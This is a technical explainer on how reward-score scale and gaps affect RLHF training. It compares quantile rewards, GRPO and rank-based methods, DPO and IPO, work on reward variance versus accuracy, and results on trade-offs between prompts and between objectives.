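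Methods that train the policy usually average scores, so they need some way to remove the gaps first. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace each score with a calibrated reward. This is the probability that the response beats a random response to the same prompt from the reference policy, with ties counting half:

C(x, y) = P(r(x, y) > r(x, z)) + ½ · P(r(x, y) = r(x, z)), where z comes from the reference policy.

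When ties are negligible, a response's calibrated reward is its quantile. This resembles the Borda count, but it uses the reward model's order instead of annotators' votes to decide each comparison. If the reference policy produces responses A, B and C equally often, their calibrated rewards are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. These values are the same whether the original scores are 2, 1 and 0 or 1.2, 1 and 0, because calibrated reward depends only on which response in each pair scores higher.

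A policy's average calibrated reward equals its win rate against the reference policy. Averaging is therefore legitimate even though the scores themselves give only an order, but the average measures how often the responses win rather than how good they are.

To estimate C, Balashankar and colleagues generated 100 responses per training prompt from the reference policy and counted how many each new response beat. Their general error bound implies a 95% chance that all the estimates for a given prompt are within 0.136 of the true values. The method is coarse at the extremes, since 100 samples can't reliably separate the best 1% of responses from the best 0.1%.

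They then trained a language model, PaLM-2 S, with these rewards and a KL penalty, and used a larger model to judge the results. At the same distance from the reference policy, the calibrated rewards gave higher win rates than several existing methods on helpfulness and harmlessness, and similar win rates on summarisation.

Developers can also apply a further function to the quantiles to suit how they will use the policy. If they will draw four responses and keep the best, average responses matter less than the chance of an excellent one. For a response at quantile u, Balashankar and colleagues used the reward e¹⁰ᵘ in this case, which puts most of the weight near the top. Best-of-4 win rates rose by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation compared with the best existing method. To protect against an attacker who draws several responses and picks the most harmful, they used −e⁻¹⁰ᵘ,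 which puts most of the weight near the bottom. This improved the corresponding win rate by up to 5%.

Another of their experiments is harder to interpret. They added a phrase, such as "Sure", to the preferred responses in the training data, and tested reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared in the worse response. Calibrated reward models made fewer mistakes. But exact calibration keeps the order of responses to each prompt, so it cannot by itself correct a pair that the original model misordered. The improvement must come from something else, perhaps a difference in how they trained the calibrated models.

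*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) also uses quantiles, but to make a normalising constant easy to compute. The method fits the policy to a separate reward for each response, because training on pairs can lower the probability of the less preferred response even when both are better than what the policy currently produces. Under a KL penalty, the exact fit requires a normalising constant, which is the average of exp(reward/β) over everything the reference policy might produce. This average is impractical to compute for ordinary scores. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, so the average is β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt.

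### The gaps in a quantile reward

Quantiles have gaps of their own, which do not depend on the original gaps. The quantile gap between two responses is the probability that the reference policy produces something ranked between them, plus half the probability of each of the two. In the table, the order A, B, C stays the same and only these probabilities change.

| Reference probabilities of A, B, C | Quantile rewards of A, B, C | Gap A to B | Gap B to C | Value of an even chance of A or C |
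|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.83, 0.50, 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.95, 0.85, 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.325 |

The preferred policy can change with how common each response is, even if nobody's opinion of the responses changes. When the three responses are equally common, always answering B is as good as tossing a coin between A and C. Always answering B is better than the coin toss if C is common (0.85 against 0.675), but worse if A is common (0.15 against 0.325).

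A gap of 0.1 between two responses' win rates means that one beats the reference policy 10 percentage points more often than the other, not that a reader would care about the difference. If the reference policy writes a thousand almost identical answers, the win rates of the best and worst can differ by nearly 1. If it almost never gives dangerous medical advice, the gap between that advice and the dullest safe answer is close to zero.

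### Ranking responses within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, removes part of the reward scale. It generates a group of responses to each prompt with the current policy and scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation (*GRRM*, 2026). Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

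This calculation removes any affine transformation, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same advantages as scores of 7, 5 and 3. A monotone transformation that isn't affine can still change the advantages. *GOPO* (2026) proposes using ranks instead, so that only the order within the group matters. The table compares GRPO's advantages with those from a simple rank rule that spaces the three responses evenly.

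| Scores of A, B, C | GRPO advantages | Evenly spaced ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 1.2, 1, 0 | 0.89, 0.51, −1.40 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 100, 1, 0 | 1.41, −0.70, −0.72 | 1, 0, −1 |

If responses A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, GRPO neither encourages nor discourages B. It encourages B if the scores are 1.2, 1 and 0, and discourages B if they are 100, 1 and 0. The ranking is correct in all three cases, so B's treatment depends on the gaps between the scores as well as on the correct ranking that *GRRM* emphasises.

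In an experiment with the language model Qwen3-4B and a Skywork reward model, GOPO produced higher average rewards than GRPO on both training and validation prompts throughout training. By step 175, GOPO had reached the validation reward that GRPO reached only at the end. Responses from GOPO's step-175 policy beat those from GRPO's final policy in 52% of direct comparisons. That is close to an even split, so the result suggests faster training more than better final responses.

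*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, recommends GOPO for subjective tasks scored by a learned reward model, and GRPO for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer and the size of the reward is informative. It adds that GOPO's advantage grows as the reward model becomes noisier. This is plausible if the noise mostly distorts the gaps between rewards, but using ranks does not help when noise reverses the order.

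The gaps between ranks within a group also depend on a policy, in this case the one being trained. As the policy improves, a response of fixed quality falls in the ranking. If every response in a group is excellent, the method still discourages the lowest-ranked ones, even when the differences are trivial. GRPO has a similar problem, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences.

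### Extreme scores and rare disasters

Rank-only methods protect against scores that are extreme by mistake. Suppose a reward model scores B at 1 and C at 0, but gives A 100 when it should be 2. A policy that answers A 2% of the time and C otherwise then has an average score of 2, twice that of always answering B. With quantile rewards, and a reference policy that gives all three responses equal probability, the first policy averages 0.18 and always answering B averages 0.5, so the mistake no longer makes the first policy look better. But if A should have ranked below C, it would still get the highest quantile reward.

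The same compression discards real differences in harm. Suppose one policy gives a response at the 90th percentile 99% of the time and a disastrous response, at the bottom of the ranking, 1% of the time. Its win rate is 89.1%. Another policy always gives a response at the 88th percentile, so its win rate is 88%. The riskier policy gets the higher quantile reward however bad the disaster is. If the ordinary responses are worth 1 and 0.98 and the disaster is worth −1,000, the riskier policy averages about −9 and the safer one 0.98.

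The size of the gaps between scores matters less for best-of-n when the order is right. Suppose the reference policy produces a disaster once in 100 responses and the reward model ranks disasters last. Best-of-4 then returns a disaster only when all four draws are disasters, which happens once in 100 million attempts. Quantile rewards offer less protection in training with a KL penalty because they only range from 0 to 1. Even the fully trained policy can reduce the odds of a disaster relative to the best response by at most a factor of e^(1/β), which is 7.4 when β is 0.5. With an accurate score of −1,000, training would practically eliminate the disaster.

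A curve such as −e⁻¹⁰ᵘ penalises the lowest quantiles more heavily, but the developer sets the size of the penalty by choosing the curve. The worst answer in a set of a hundred harmless ones therefore gets the same penalty as the worst in a set of a hundred that includes dangerous advice.

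## How do score gaps change the policy that training produces?

Standard RLHF uses the gaps between scores, while best-of-n sampling and rank-based rewards use only their order. Under the KL-regularised objective, the gap between two responses' scores determines how much more often the trained policy gives one than the other. Gaps also affect how quickly training reaches that policy. Both effects occur whether or not the gaps are correct.

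### The exact solution

For a single prompt, the objective is to choose the probabilities π(y) that maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum Z turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

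The objective is then β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. The probability π* gives each response is proportional to the response's reference probability times exp(score/β).

The table applies this formula to our three responses, with a reference policy that produces each of them a third of the time.

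| Scores of A, B, C | β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1.2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| 1.2, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.002 |

Adding 10 to every score multiplies each term and Z by the same factor, which cancels. The arbitrary zero point of Bradley–Terry scores therefore doesn't affect the policy, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. Doubling every score also has no effect if the developer doubles β.

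The relative spacing of the scores can't be absorbed in this way. The odds of A over B are

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

If answers A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the odds are 2.72 to 1 for A over B and for B over C. If they score 1.2, 1 and 0 instead, lowering β to 0.2 gives the same odds for A over B but raises the odds for B over C to 148 to 1. No value of β reproduces both of the original odds with these scores. The spacing stops mattering only when β is much smaller than every gap, because the policy then almost always answers A. At β = 0.1, it answers A more than 99.99% of the time with the evenly spaced scores, but only 88% of the time with the unevenly spaced ones.

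Developers normally use one β for all prompts, so β can't correct for a unit that varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose the distracted annotators from our earlier example judge poems and the attentive ones judge arithmetic. The same utilities of 2, 1 and 0 become scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for the poems but stay 2, 1 and 0 for the arithmetic answers. The trained policy then gives the best poem 51% of the time and the best arithmetic answer 67% of the time.

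The link function also affects the policy that training produces from a given set of judgements. Suppose A beats B in 99% of judgements and B beats C in 75%. With a logistic link and β set to 1, training multiplies the odds of B over C by 3 and the odds of A over B by 99. With a normal link and β chosen so that training still multiplies the odds of B over C by 3, it multiplies the odds of A over B by only 44.

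### The same scale without a reward model

The exact solution can also be solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y given x) / π₀(y given x) ) + β log Z(x).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this equation to train a policy directly on comparisons. Z(x) is expensive to estimate, because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for two responses to one prompt and cancels when we take the gap between their scores. Substituting the gap into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

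P(y preferred to y′) = σ( β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − β log( π(y′) / π₀(y′) ) ).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy to make the observed labels as probable as possible under this formula. It minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss, but replaces the reward model's score with β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. If the policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, their implicit rewards at β = 1 are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, each 1.31 below our original score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, implicit rewards can represent any reward function up to a constant for each prompt.

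DPO makes the same assumption about scale as a Bradley–Terry reward model, even though it outputs no explicit scores. If 73% of annotators choose A over B, the loss for that pair is lowest when training has multiplied the model's odds of producing A over B by exp(1/β). That factor is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

### Labels that never conflict

Unanimous labels push Bradley–Terry gaps towards infinity. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if A always beats B, the exact solution gives B a probability of zero. The KL penalty has no effect on this pair, however large its weight β, because an infinite gap divided by any finite β is still infinite.

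The problem arises even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and the best fit to their labels again eliminates B. The usual single label per pair has the same effect.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF is more robust in practice because its reward models underfit. Developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference policy. DPO loses this protection by skipping the reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* warns that DPO may converge to a policy that always gives the same response. Stopping training early can prevent this.

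To find an alternative, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define a more general objective, which is to maximise

E[ Ψ( p(y preferred to y′) ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here y comes from the policy being trained and y′ comes from a fixed comparison policy μ. p is the choice frequency, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. They prove that if Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, this objective has the same solution as RLHF and DPO. The log-odds rise about as much when p goes from 99% to 99.6% as when it goes from 50% to 73%, and they have no upper limit.

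The paper proposes identity preference optimisation (IPO), which leaves the frequency as it is, so Ψ(p) = p. A response's reward is then its average win rate against μ. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so training can change the odds between two responses by at most a factor of exp(1/β). The table compares the solutions when β = 1 and both μ and the reference policy produce A, B and C equally often.

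| Judgements | Policy under RLHF or DPO (A, B, C) | Policy under IPO (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry frequencies from scores 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 |
| Unanimous for A over B, B over C and A over C | 1, 0, 0 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.23 |

A smaller β would move the IPO policy further from the reference policy, but every response would keep some probability.

IPO can also learn directly from labelled pairs. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, its loss is

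[ log( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) ) − 1/(2β) ]².

Each label pulls the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one towards a point 1/(2β) above their value under the reference policy. When annotators disagree about a pair, their labels pull in opposite directions, and the squared loss is lowest at the average of the targets. If a share p choose A over B, and no other comparisons involve these responses, the log-odds of A over B rise by (p − ½)/β. A 75% majority produces a rise of 0.25/β, and a unanimous vote produces twice that. If the true share is 80% but the only label favours A, the rise is 0.5/β instead of 0.3/β, a limited error of 0.2/β.

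IPO also involves a choice of scale, since it makes gaps proportional to differences in win rate, whereas Bradley–Terry makes them proportional to differences in log-odds. In the unanimous case, the IPO rewards of A, B and C are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. These are the same as the quantile rewards discussed earlier, and they also depend on how common each response is. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the IPO solution depends separately on the reference policy and on the policy that supplies the responses for comparison. Two developers with the same annotators and reference policy can therefore get different results if they sample their comparisons differently.

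On the other hand, IPO doesn't require that choice frequencies fit a set of scores. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) counts this and IPO's bounded rewards as advantages. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60% of judgements, all three have a win rate of 50% against a comparison policy that produces them equally often. Training then leaves the reference policy unchanged.

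*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) identifies a drawback of the bounded target. If the reference policy strongly favours the worse response, a fixed margin may not be enough to reverse the order. Suppose the reference policy produces the worse response ten times as often as the better one, and β is 0.5, so the margin is 1. The trained policy reaches zero loss on that pair while still producing the worse response 3.7 times as often.

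*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that both DPO and IPO control only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. If the reference policy gives A and B 30% each, an IPO-trained policy with β = 0.5 could give them 3% and 1.1% and still match IPO's target ratio. The other 96% could go to responses that nobody compared. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique solution, but only if the comparisons cover every response the reference policy can produce, which is impossible for a language model.

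### Accuracy and reward variance

The exact solution describes where training should end up. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study how long it takes to make progress towards it. They compare two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that it puts in the right order. Reward variance measures how widely its scores differ among the responses that the current policy is likely to produce:

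Var = E[ (r(y) − average score)² ] = ½ E[ (r(y) − r(y′))² ],

where y and y′ are independent responses from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, and variance depends on their gaps. If A, B and C are equally likely, scores of 2, 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.67 and scores of 1.2, 1 and 0 have a variance of 0.28, although both sets are perfectly accurate.

Variance also depends on the policy. If the policy answers C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each, the variance of the scores 2, 1 and 0 falls to 0.05, because nearly all responses get the same score.

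Low variance slows training because policy-gradient methods, the usual optimisers in RLHF, learn from differences between a response's score and the average. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Raising the logit of y slightly changes the average score at a rate of

π(y) · (r(y) − average score).

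For three equally likely responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the rates are 0.33, 0 and −0.33. If the scores are 0.002, 0.001 and 0, the rates are a thousand times smaller, and the optimiser has almost no gradient to follow.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least

constant / V^(1/3),

where V is the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. Reducing V by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to both the learned reward and the true one, with or without a KL penalty. For the simplest kind of policy, they prove a stronger bound proportional to 1/√V, where V is the variance for the prompt in question, so the same reduction makes the minimum time about 32 times as long.

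A flat initial slope would not prove this, because the slope could steepen quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues rule that out by showing that the higher derivatives are also small. However, the constant depends on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters, and in theory this sensitivity could grow during training and offset the low variance. The analysis also assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Its finding that low variance makes training slow does not imply that high variance makes it fast.

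### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

A reward model can order every pair correctly and still train a policy poorly, because accuracy puts no lower limit on the variance of its scores. Razin and colleagues prove this for the simplest kind of policy by constructing two reward models for the same prompt.

The accurate model ranks all responses correctly but puts their scores within an interval of width 1/T. Improving the true reward by a given amount then takes time at least proportional to T, which can be arbitrarily large. The inaccurate model gives a score of 1 to one good response and scores near zero to all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, its accuracy is at most 0.2%. Yet if the KL penalty is weak enough, the policy achieves the same improvement in time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the good response's initial probability.

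The accurate model's scores could be the true rewards multiplied by a tiny number, so that their relative spacing is perfect and only their unit is too small. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying the scores back up can cause problems, because in practice the optimiser estimates the slope from a few sampled responses, and the multiplication also increases the noise in that estimate. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results.

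Razin and colleagues also describe an accurate reward model that gives a high score to a response the initial policy almost never produces and nearly equal scores to the likely ones. The scores already span a wide range, so the policy learns slowly because of their relative spacing. Another policy could learn quickly from the same model if it often produced the high-scoring response. Razin and colleagues use this idea to prove that no ranking of reward models holds for every policy. In best-of-n sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

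### The experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the "ground truth" in place of human preferences. They relabelled the UltraFeedback data set with it, trained five reward models on 80% of the data, and kept the rest for training a language model, Pythia-2.8B. The reward models differed in how many of their training prompts had on-policy responses, which the language model generated before reinforcement learning. The other prompts kept their UltraFeedback responses.

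A sixth reward model multiplied the ground-truth rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which kept every pair in the right order but reduced the variance. All the rewards were then put on a common scale.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
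| Trained on 75% on-policy data | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained on 50% on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on 25% on-policy data | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained on 0% on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, shrunk on half of prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch of training, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in the ground truth reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the ground truth increase, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback responses. An average of accuracy and variance predicted the ground truth increase best, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, and Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship with accuracy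 can vary with the models included.

Training with the shrunk model raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. This shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it is weak evidence about spacing, because multiplying all of a prompt's scores by 0.001 leaves their relative spacing unchanged. The shrinking mostly removes half of the prompts from training. With the experiments' KL coefficient of 0.05, a gap of 1 that shrinks to 0.001 changes the target odds by only 2%, so even unlimited training would leave the policy close to where it started on those prompts.

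Comparing the five trained models doesn't separate the effects of variance and accuracy either, because their variance and their accuracy on the policy's responses rise together. Comparing them with the unmodified ground truth is more informative. In the first couple of epochs, training on a reward model could raise the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth itself, even though the model misordered about a third of the policy's response pairs. With longer training, the gains from the trained models levelled off sooner than those from the ground truth and could reverse, as the policy exploited the models' mistakes. More accurate models also typically achieved a given ground-truth reward with less change to the initial policy.

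Razin and colleagues also used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to train several Pythia and Llama-3.2 language models of up to about 3 billion parameters. Which reward model produced the highest ground-truth reward depended on the language model. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest score on the RewardBench benchmark, had the highest variance for every initial policy and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for this increase to lead to a higher ground-truth reward.

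### What normalisation removes

Razin and colleagues normalised each reward model by subtracting one mean and dividing by one standard deviation, both calculated from 5,000 responses to 500 prompts. This removes differences in overall offset and scale between models, so their variances can be compared. Differences in spread between prompts remain, which is why normalisation did not remove the factor of 0.001 on half of the prompts.

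GRPO instead normalises scores within each prompt's group of responses. This removes each prompt's zero point and unit, so it would have undone the shrinking and compensated for the distracted annotators who judged our poems. But it treats small differences in value the same way as a small unit.

Dividing a group's scores by their standard deviation s preserves their relative spacing, which still affects the policy. The division has the same effect on the exact solution as multiplying β by s. If we hold s at its value under our equal reference policy and set β to 1, the evenly spaced scores give A, B and C probabilities of 0.72, 0.21 and 0.06, while the other scores give them 0.56, 0.38 and 0.06. In practice, s changes during training because the policy's responses become more alike.

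The group's standard deviation also depends on which responses the policy samples. Suppose a group contains A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Adding a fourth response with a score of −20 raises the standard deviation from 0.82 to 9.1, and the advantages become 0.69, 0.58, 0.47 and −1.73. The gap between the advantages of A and B shrinks from 1.22 to 0.11, so training on this group teaches the policy to avoid the fourth response but almost nothing about which of the others is best.

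### Gaps that matter and gaps that are right

A large gap can speed up training without being correct. In the theorem, the policy improves quickly under the inaccurate reward model because that model overstates one good response's lead and gives all the others very low scores. In the experiments, the trained reward models had larger variances than the ground truth they were trained to approximate, which helped early in policy training. The ground truth was also a reward model, so the experiments don't show whether its gaps matched how strongly people prefer one response to another.

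Razin and colleagues suggest that developers could increase variance by encouraging wider margins when they train the reward model. Pukdee and colleagues add that a reward with large margins is easier to learn from comparisons. But if a policy's likely responses are almost equally good, a reward model with correct gaps will have low variance, and widening those gaps would add no information about what annotators prefer.

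The rewritten objective, β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*), lets us calculate how much incorrect gaps reduce the objective value. A policy trained on the wrong scores falls short of the best possible value by β times its KL divergence from the policy that the right scores would have produced. Suppose responses A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, but the reward model scores them 1.2, 1 and 0. The order is right, so the reward model's accuracy is 100%. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the reference policy has an objective value of 1.00, the best policy 1.31 and the trained policy 1.23, so the wrong spacing loses about a quarter of the possible gain. If the true values and the scores are swapped, accuracy is still 100%, but the policy moves too far towards A and loses almost two thirds of the possible gain.

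## Can an order settle trade-offs between prompts, objectives and people?

If one policy gives better medical answers and another writes better poems, ranking them on each task doesn't determine which is better overall, because that depends on how much each improvement is worth. The same problem arises when a developer wants a model to be both helpful and harmless, or when the model serves people who disagree. The order of the options is enough only when nobody has to give up one improvement to get another.

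### Two developers with the same labels

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences between whole policies. Preferring one response to another then means preferring one of two policies that differ only on that prompt. If preferences between policies meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, the developer ranks policies by

V(π) = Σₓ Σ_y π(y given x) r(x, y),

which adds up the policy's average reward on every prompt x. The reward r(x, y) includes how much the prompt matters. The formula comes from the economics of choice under uncertainty, where an action has different results in different states of the world. Prompts take the place of states here, and responses take the place of results.

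Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the developer's favourite policy if its only data are labels that show which of two responses to a prompt is better. Every such algorithm fails for some preference and some set of feasible policies. Their proof needs only two prompts and two policies. In the table, a medical question and a request for a poem each have three responses, A, B and C. Policy 1 answers the medical question with A and the poem request with B, and policy 2 does the reverse.

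| | Medical rewards of A, B, C | Poem rewards of A, B, C | Value of policy 1 | Value of policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 6, 3, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Second developer | 2, 1, 0 | 6, 3, 0 | 5 | 7 |

Both developers rank A above B and B above C on each prompt, so they would label every pair the same way. An algorithm that receives the same data from both must return the same policy to both, and that policy is wrong for one of them no matter how many labels they collect.

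A separate cardinal scale for each prompt would not settle the disagreement either. On both the medical question and the poem, the two developers think B is exactly as good as a coin toss between A and C, so they agree about every lottery over responses to a single prompt. They disagree only about how much improvement on one prompt is worth a given improvement on the other.

The proof assumes that labels always favour the better response. If annotators instead follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the same noise on every prompt, the first developer's annotators choose A over B in 95% of medical judgements and 73% of poem judgements, while the second developer's choose A in 73% of medical judgements and 95% of poem judgements. Enough repeated judgements would then distinguish the developers. Bradley–Terry training thus gives an exchange rate between prompts, but the rate is right only if annotators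 are equally reliable on every prompt. If each developer's annotators were three times as noisy on the prompt that developer cares about more, all four frequencies would be 73% and the two developers' data would again be identical.

The developers could also reveal the difference by asking a labeller to choose between policy 1 and policy 2. That choice is ordinal too, but it covers both prompts at once. Such questions become impractical for complete language models, and Whitfill and Slocum say a labeller might take weeks to decide between two.

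### What can change without changing the best policy

Whitfill and Slocum also work out how far preferences between policies determine the rewards. Two reward functions represent the same preferences if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x),

where a is one positive factor for all prompts and b(x) is a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. The constants make no difference because every policy has to answer every prompt, so adding 10 to all the poem rewards raises the value of every policy by 10. The factor has to be the same everywhere because changing it for one prompt changes the exchange rate. Multiplying the first developer's poem rewards by 9 would give rewards of 18, 9 and 0, and policy 2 would become the better one.

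Preferences between policies therefore depend on the size of the reward gaps between responses to each prompt, not on whether one prompt's responses score higher than another's. If the first developer's poem rewards are 12, 11 and 10, every poem scores above every medical answer, but policy 1 is still better than policy 2 by two points.

The order-consistency condition of Sun and colleagues does compare responses to different prompts. But a reward model can rank all policies correctly without meeting this condition, as in the example with 10 added points, and can choose the wrong policy while meeting it. Suppose a reward model learns 3.5, 3 and 0 for the first developer's medical answers and the correct 2, 1 and 0 for the poems. All six responses keep their order, including the tie at zero, but policy 1 now scores 4.5 and policy 2 scores 5.

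### When the order is enough

Whitfill and Slocum make different assumptions from Sun and colleagues about which policies are feasible, which is why Whitfill and Slocum's theorem seems to contradict Sun and colleagues' claim that a reward model only needs to be right up to a monotone transformation.

Suppose a third policy answers both prompts with A. Both developers value it at 8 and rank it first, so their disagreement about the exchange rate no longer affects the choice. In general, if a policy can choose its response to each prompt independently, the best policy gives the best response to every prompt, whatever the gaps are. Best-of-n sampling comes close to this independence because it draws and selects responses separately for each prompt. Sun and colleagues' claim assumes an optimiser of this kind.

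The proof of the impossibility theorem leaves out the third policy. Whitfill and Slocum interpret the feasible policies as those that the network's weights can represent and that stay close enough to the pretrained model. One set of weights produces the answers to all prompts, so a change that improves the poems may make the medical answers worse. The simplest case of this restriction is a developer who must release one of two finished models.

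A limit on the total KL divergence from the reference policy also forces a trade-off between prompts. Suppose two prompts each have two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy. The reward gap is 3 on one prompt and 1 on the other, and the KL divergences on the two prompts may add up to at most 0.61. The best policy uses 82% of this allowance on the prompt with the larger gap, where it gives the better response 95% of the time, compared with 73% on the other prompt. Swapping the gaps would swap the two prompts' shares of the allowance but leave the order of the responses unchanged, so the order doesn't determine how to divide the allowance.

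Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with DPO and tracked the loss on 100 validation examples. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. They conclude that training makes trade-offs between prompts without any data on how to make them.

The observation is weaker evidence than it seems. DPO normally starts from the reference policy, so both responses in every pair begin with an implicit reward of zero. The loss on a pair ends higher than it started only if training has made the rejected response more likely relative to the chosen one. The 27% is therefore the share of validation pairs that the trained model's implicit rewards put in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 73%. Pukdee and colleagues' reward models were 74% to 82% accurate on their test pairs, so this error rate is not unusual.

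Conflict between prompts could cause such errors, but so could wrong labels or a failure to generalise from the training pairs. With 100 examples, the standard error is about 4 percentage points. To show a trade-off, one would have to correct the model on the failed examples, for instance by training on them, and find that it then did worse on others. Trade-offs probably occur in a model with limited capacity, but this experiment does not measure how common they are.

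### Adding reward models together

Developers often train separate reward models for separate objectives and add their scores. The sum depends on the gaps in each model's scores, even if the optimiser uses only the order of the sums. Suppose a harmlessness model gives responses A, B and C scores of 0, 0.8 and 1. If a helpfulness model gives them 2, 1 and 0, the sums are 2, 1.8 and 1, and best-of-n picks A when it draws all three. If the helpfulness scores are 1.2, 1 and 0, which rank the responses in the same order, the sums are 1.2, 1.8 and 1, and it picks B. A monotone transformation of one model's scores can therefore change which response best-of-n picks, although a monotone transformation of the summed score cannot.

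A weighted sum makes the exchange rate between objectives explicit, but the developer has to choose the weight. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, instead derive a rule from the goal of producing responses that are good on every objective. They call a response good on an objective if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a response is good is σ(r − r_ref), where r is its score and r_ref is the reference response's score.

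Before normalisation, KL-regularised training with a reward u multiplies a response's reference probability by exp(u/β). If u is the logarithm of the probability of being good, and β is 1, training multiplies by that probability itself, which is how Bayes' rule updates the reference policy on the information that the response is good. For several objectives, the rule is to add the logarithms:

u(x, y) = Σᵢ log σ( rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ_ref(x) ).

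If the judgements on different objectives are independent given the prompt and response, this equals the log probability that the response is good on all objectives. Subtracting the reference score also removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's Bradley–Terry scores, which would otherwise change the result of a non-linear transformation.

In Wang and colleagues' example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two objectives. Another beats it 45% of the time on one objective and 99% on the other. Measured relative to the reference, each response's Bradley–Terry scores add up to 4.39, because the second response's high score on one objective makes up for its low score on the other. The first response has a 0.81 probability of being good on both objectives and the second has 0.45, so the new rule favours the first by a factor of 1.8.

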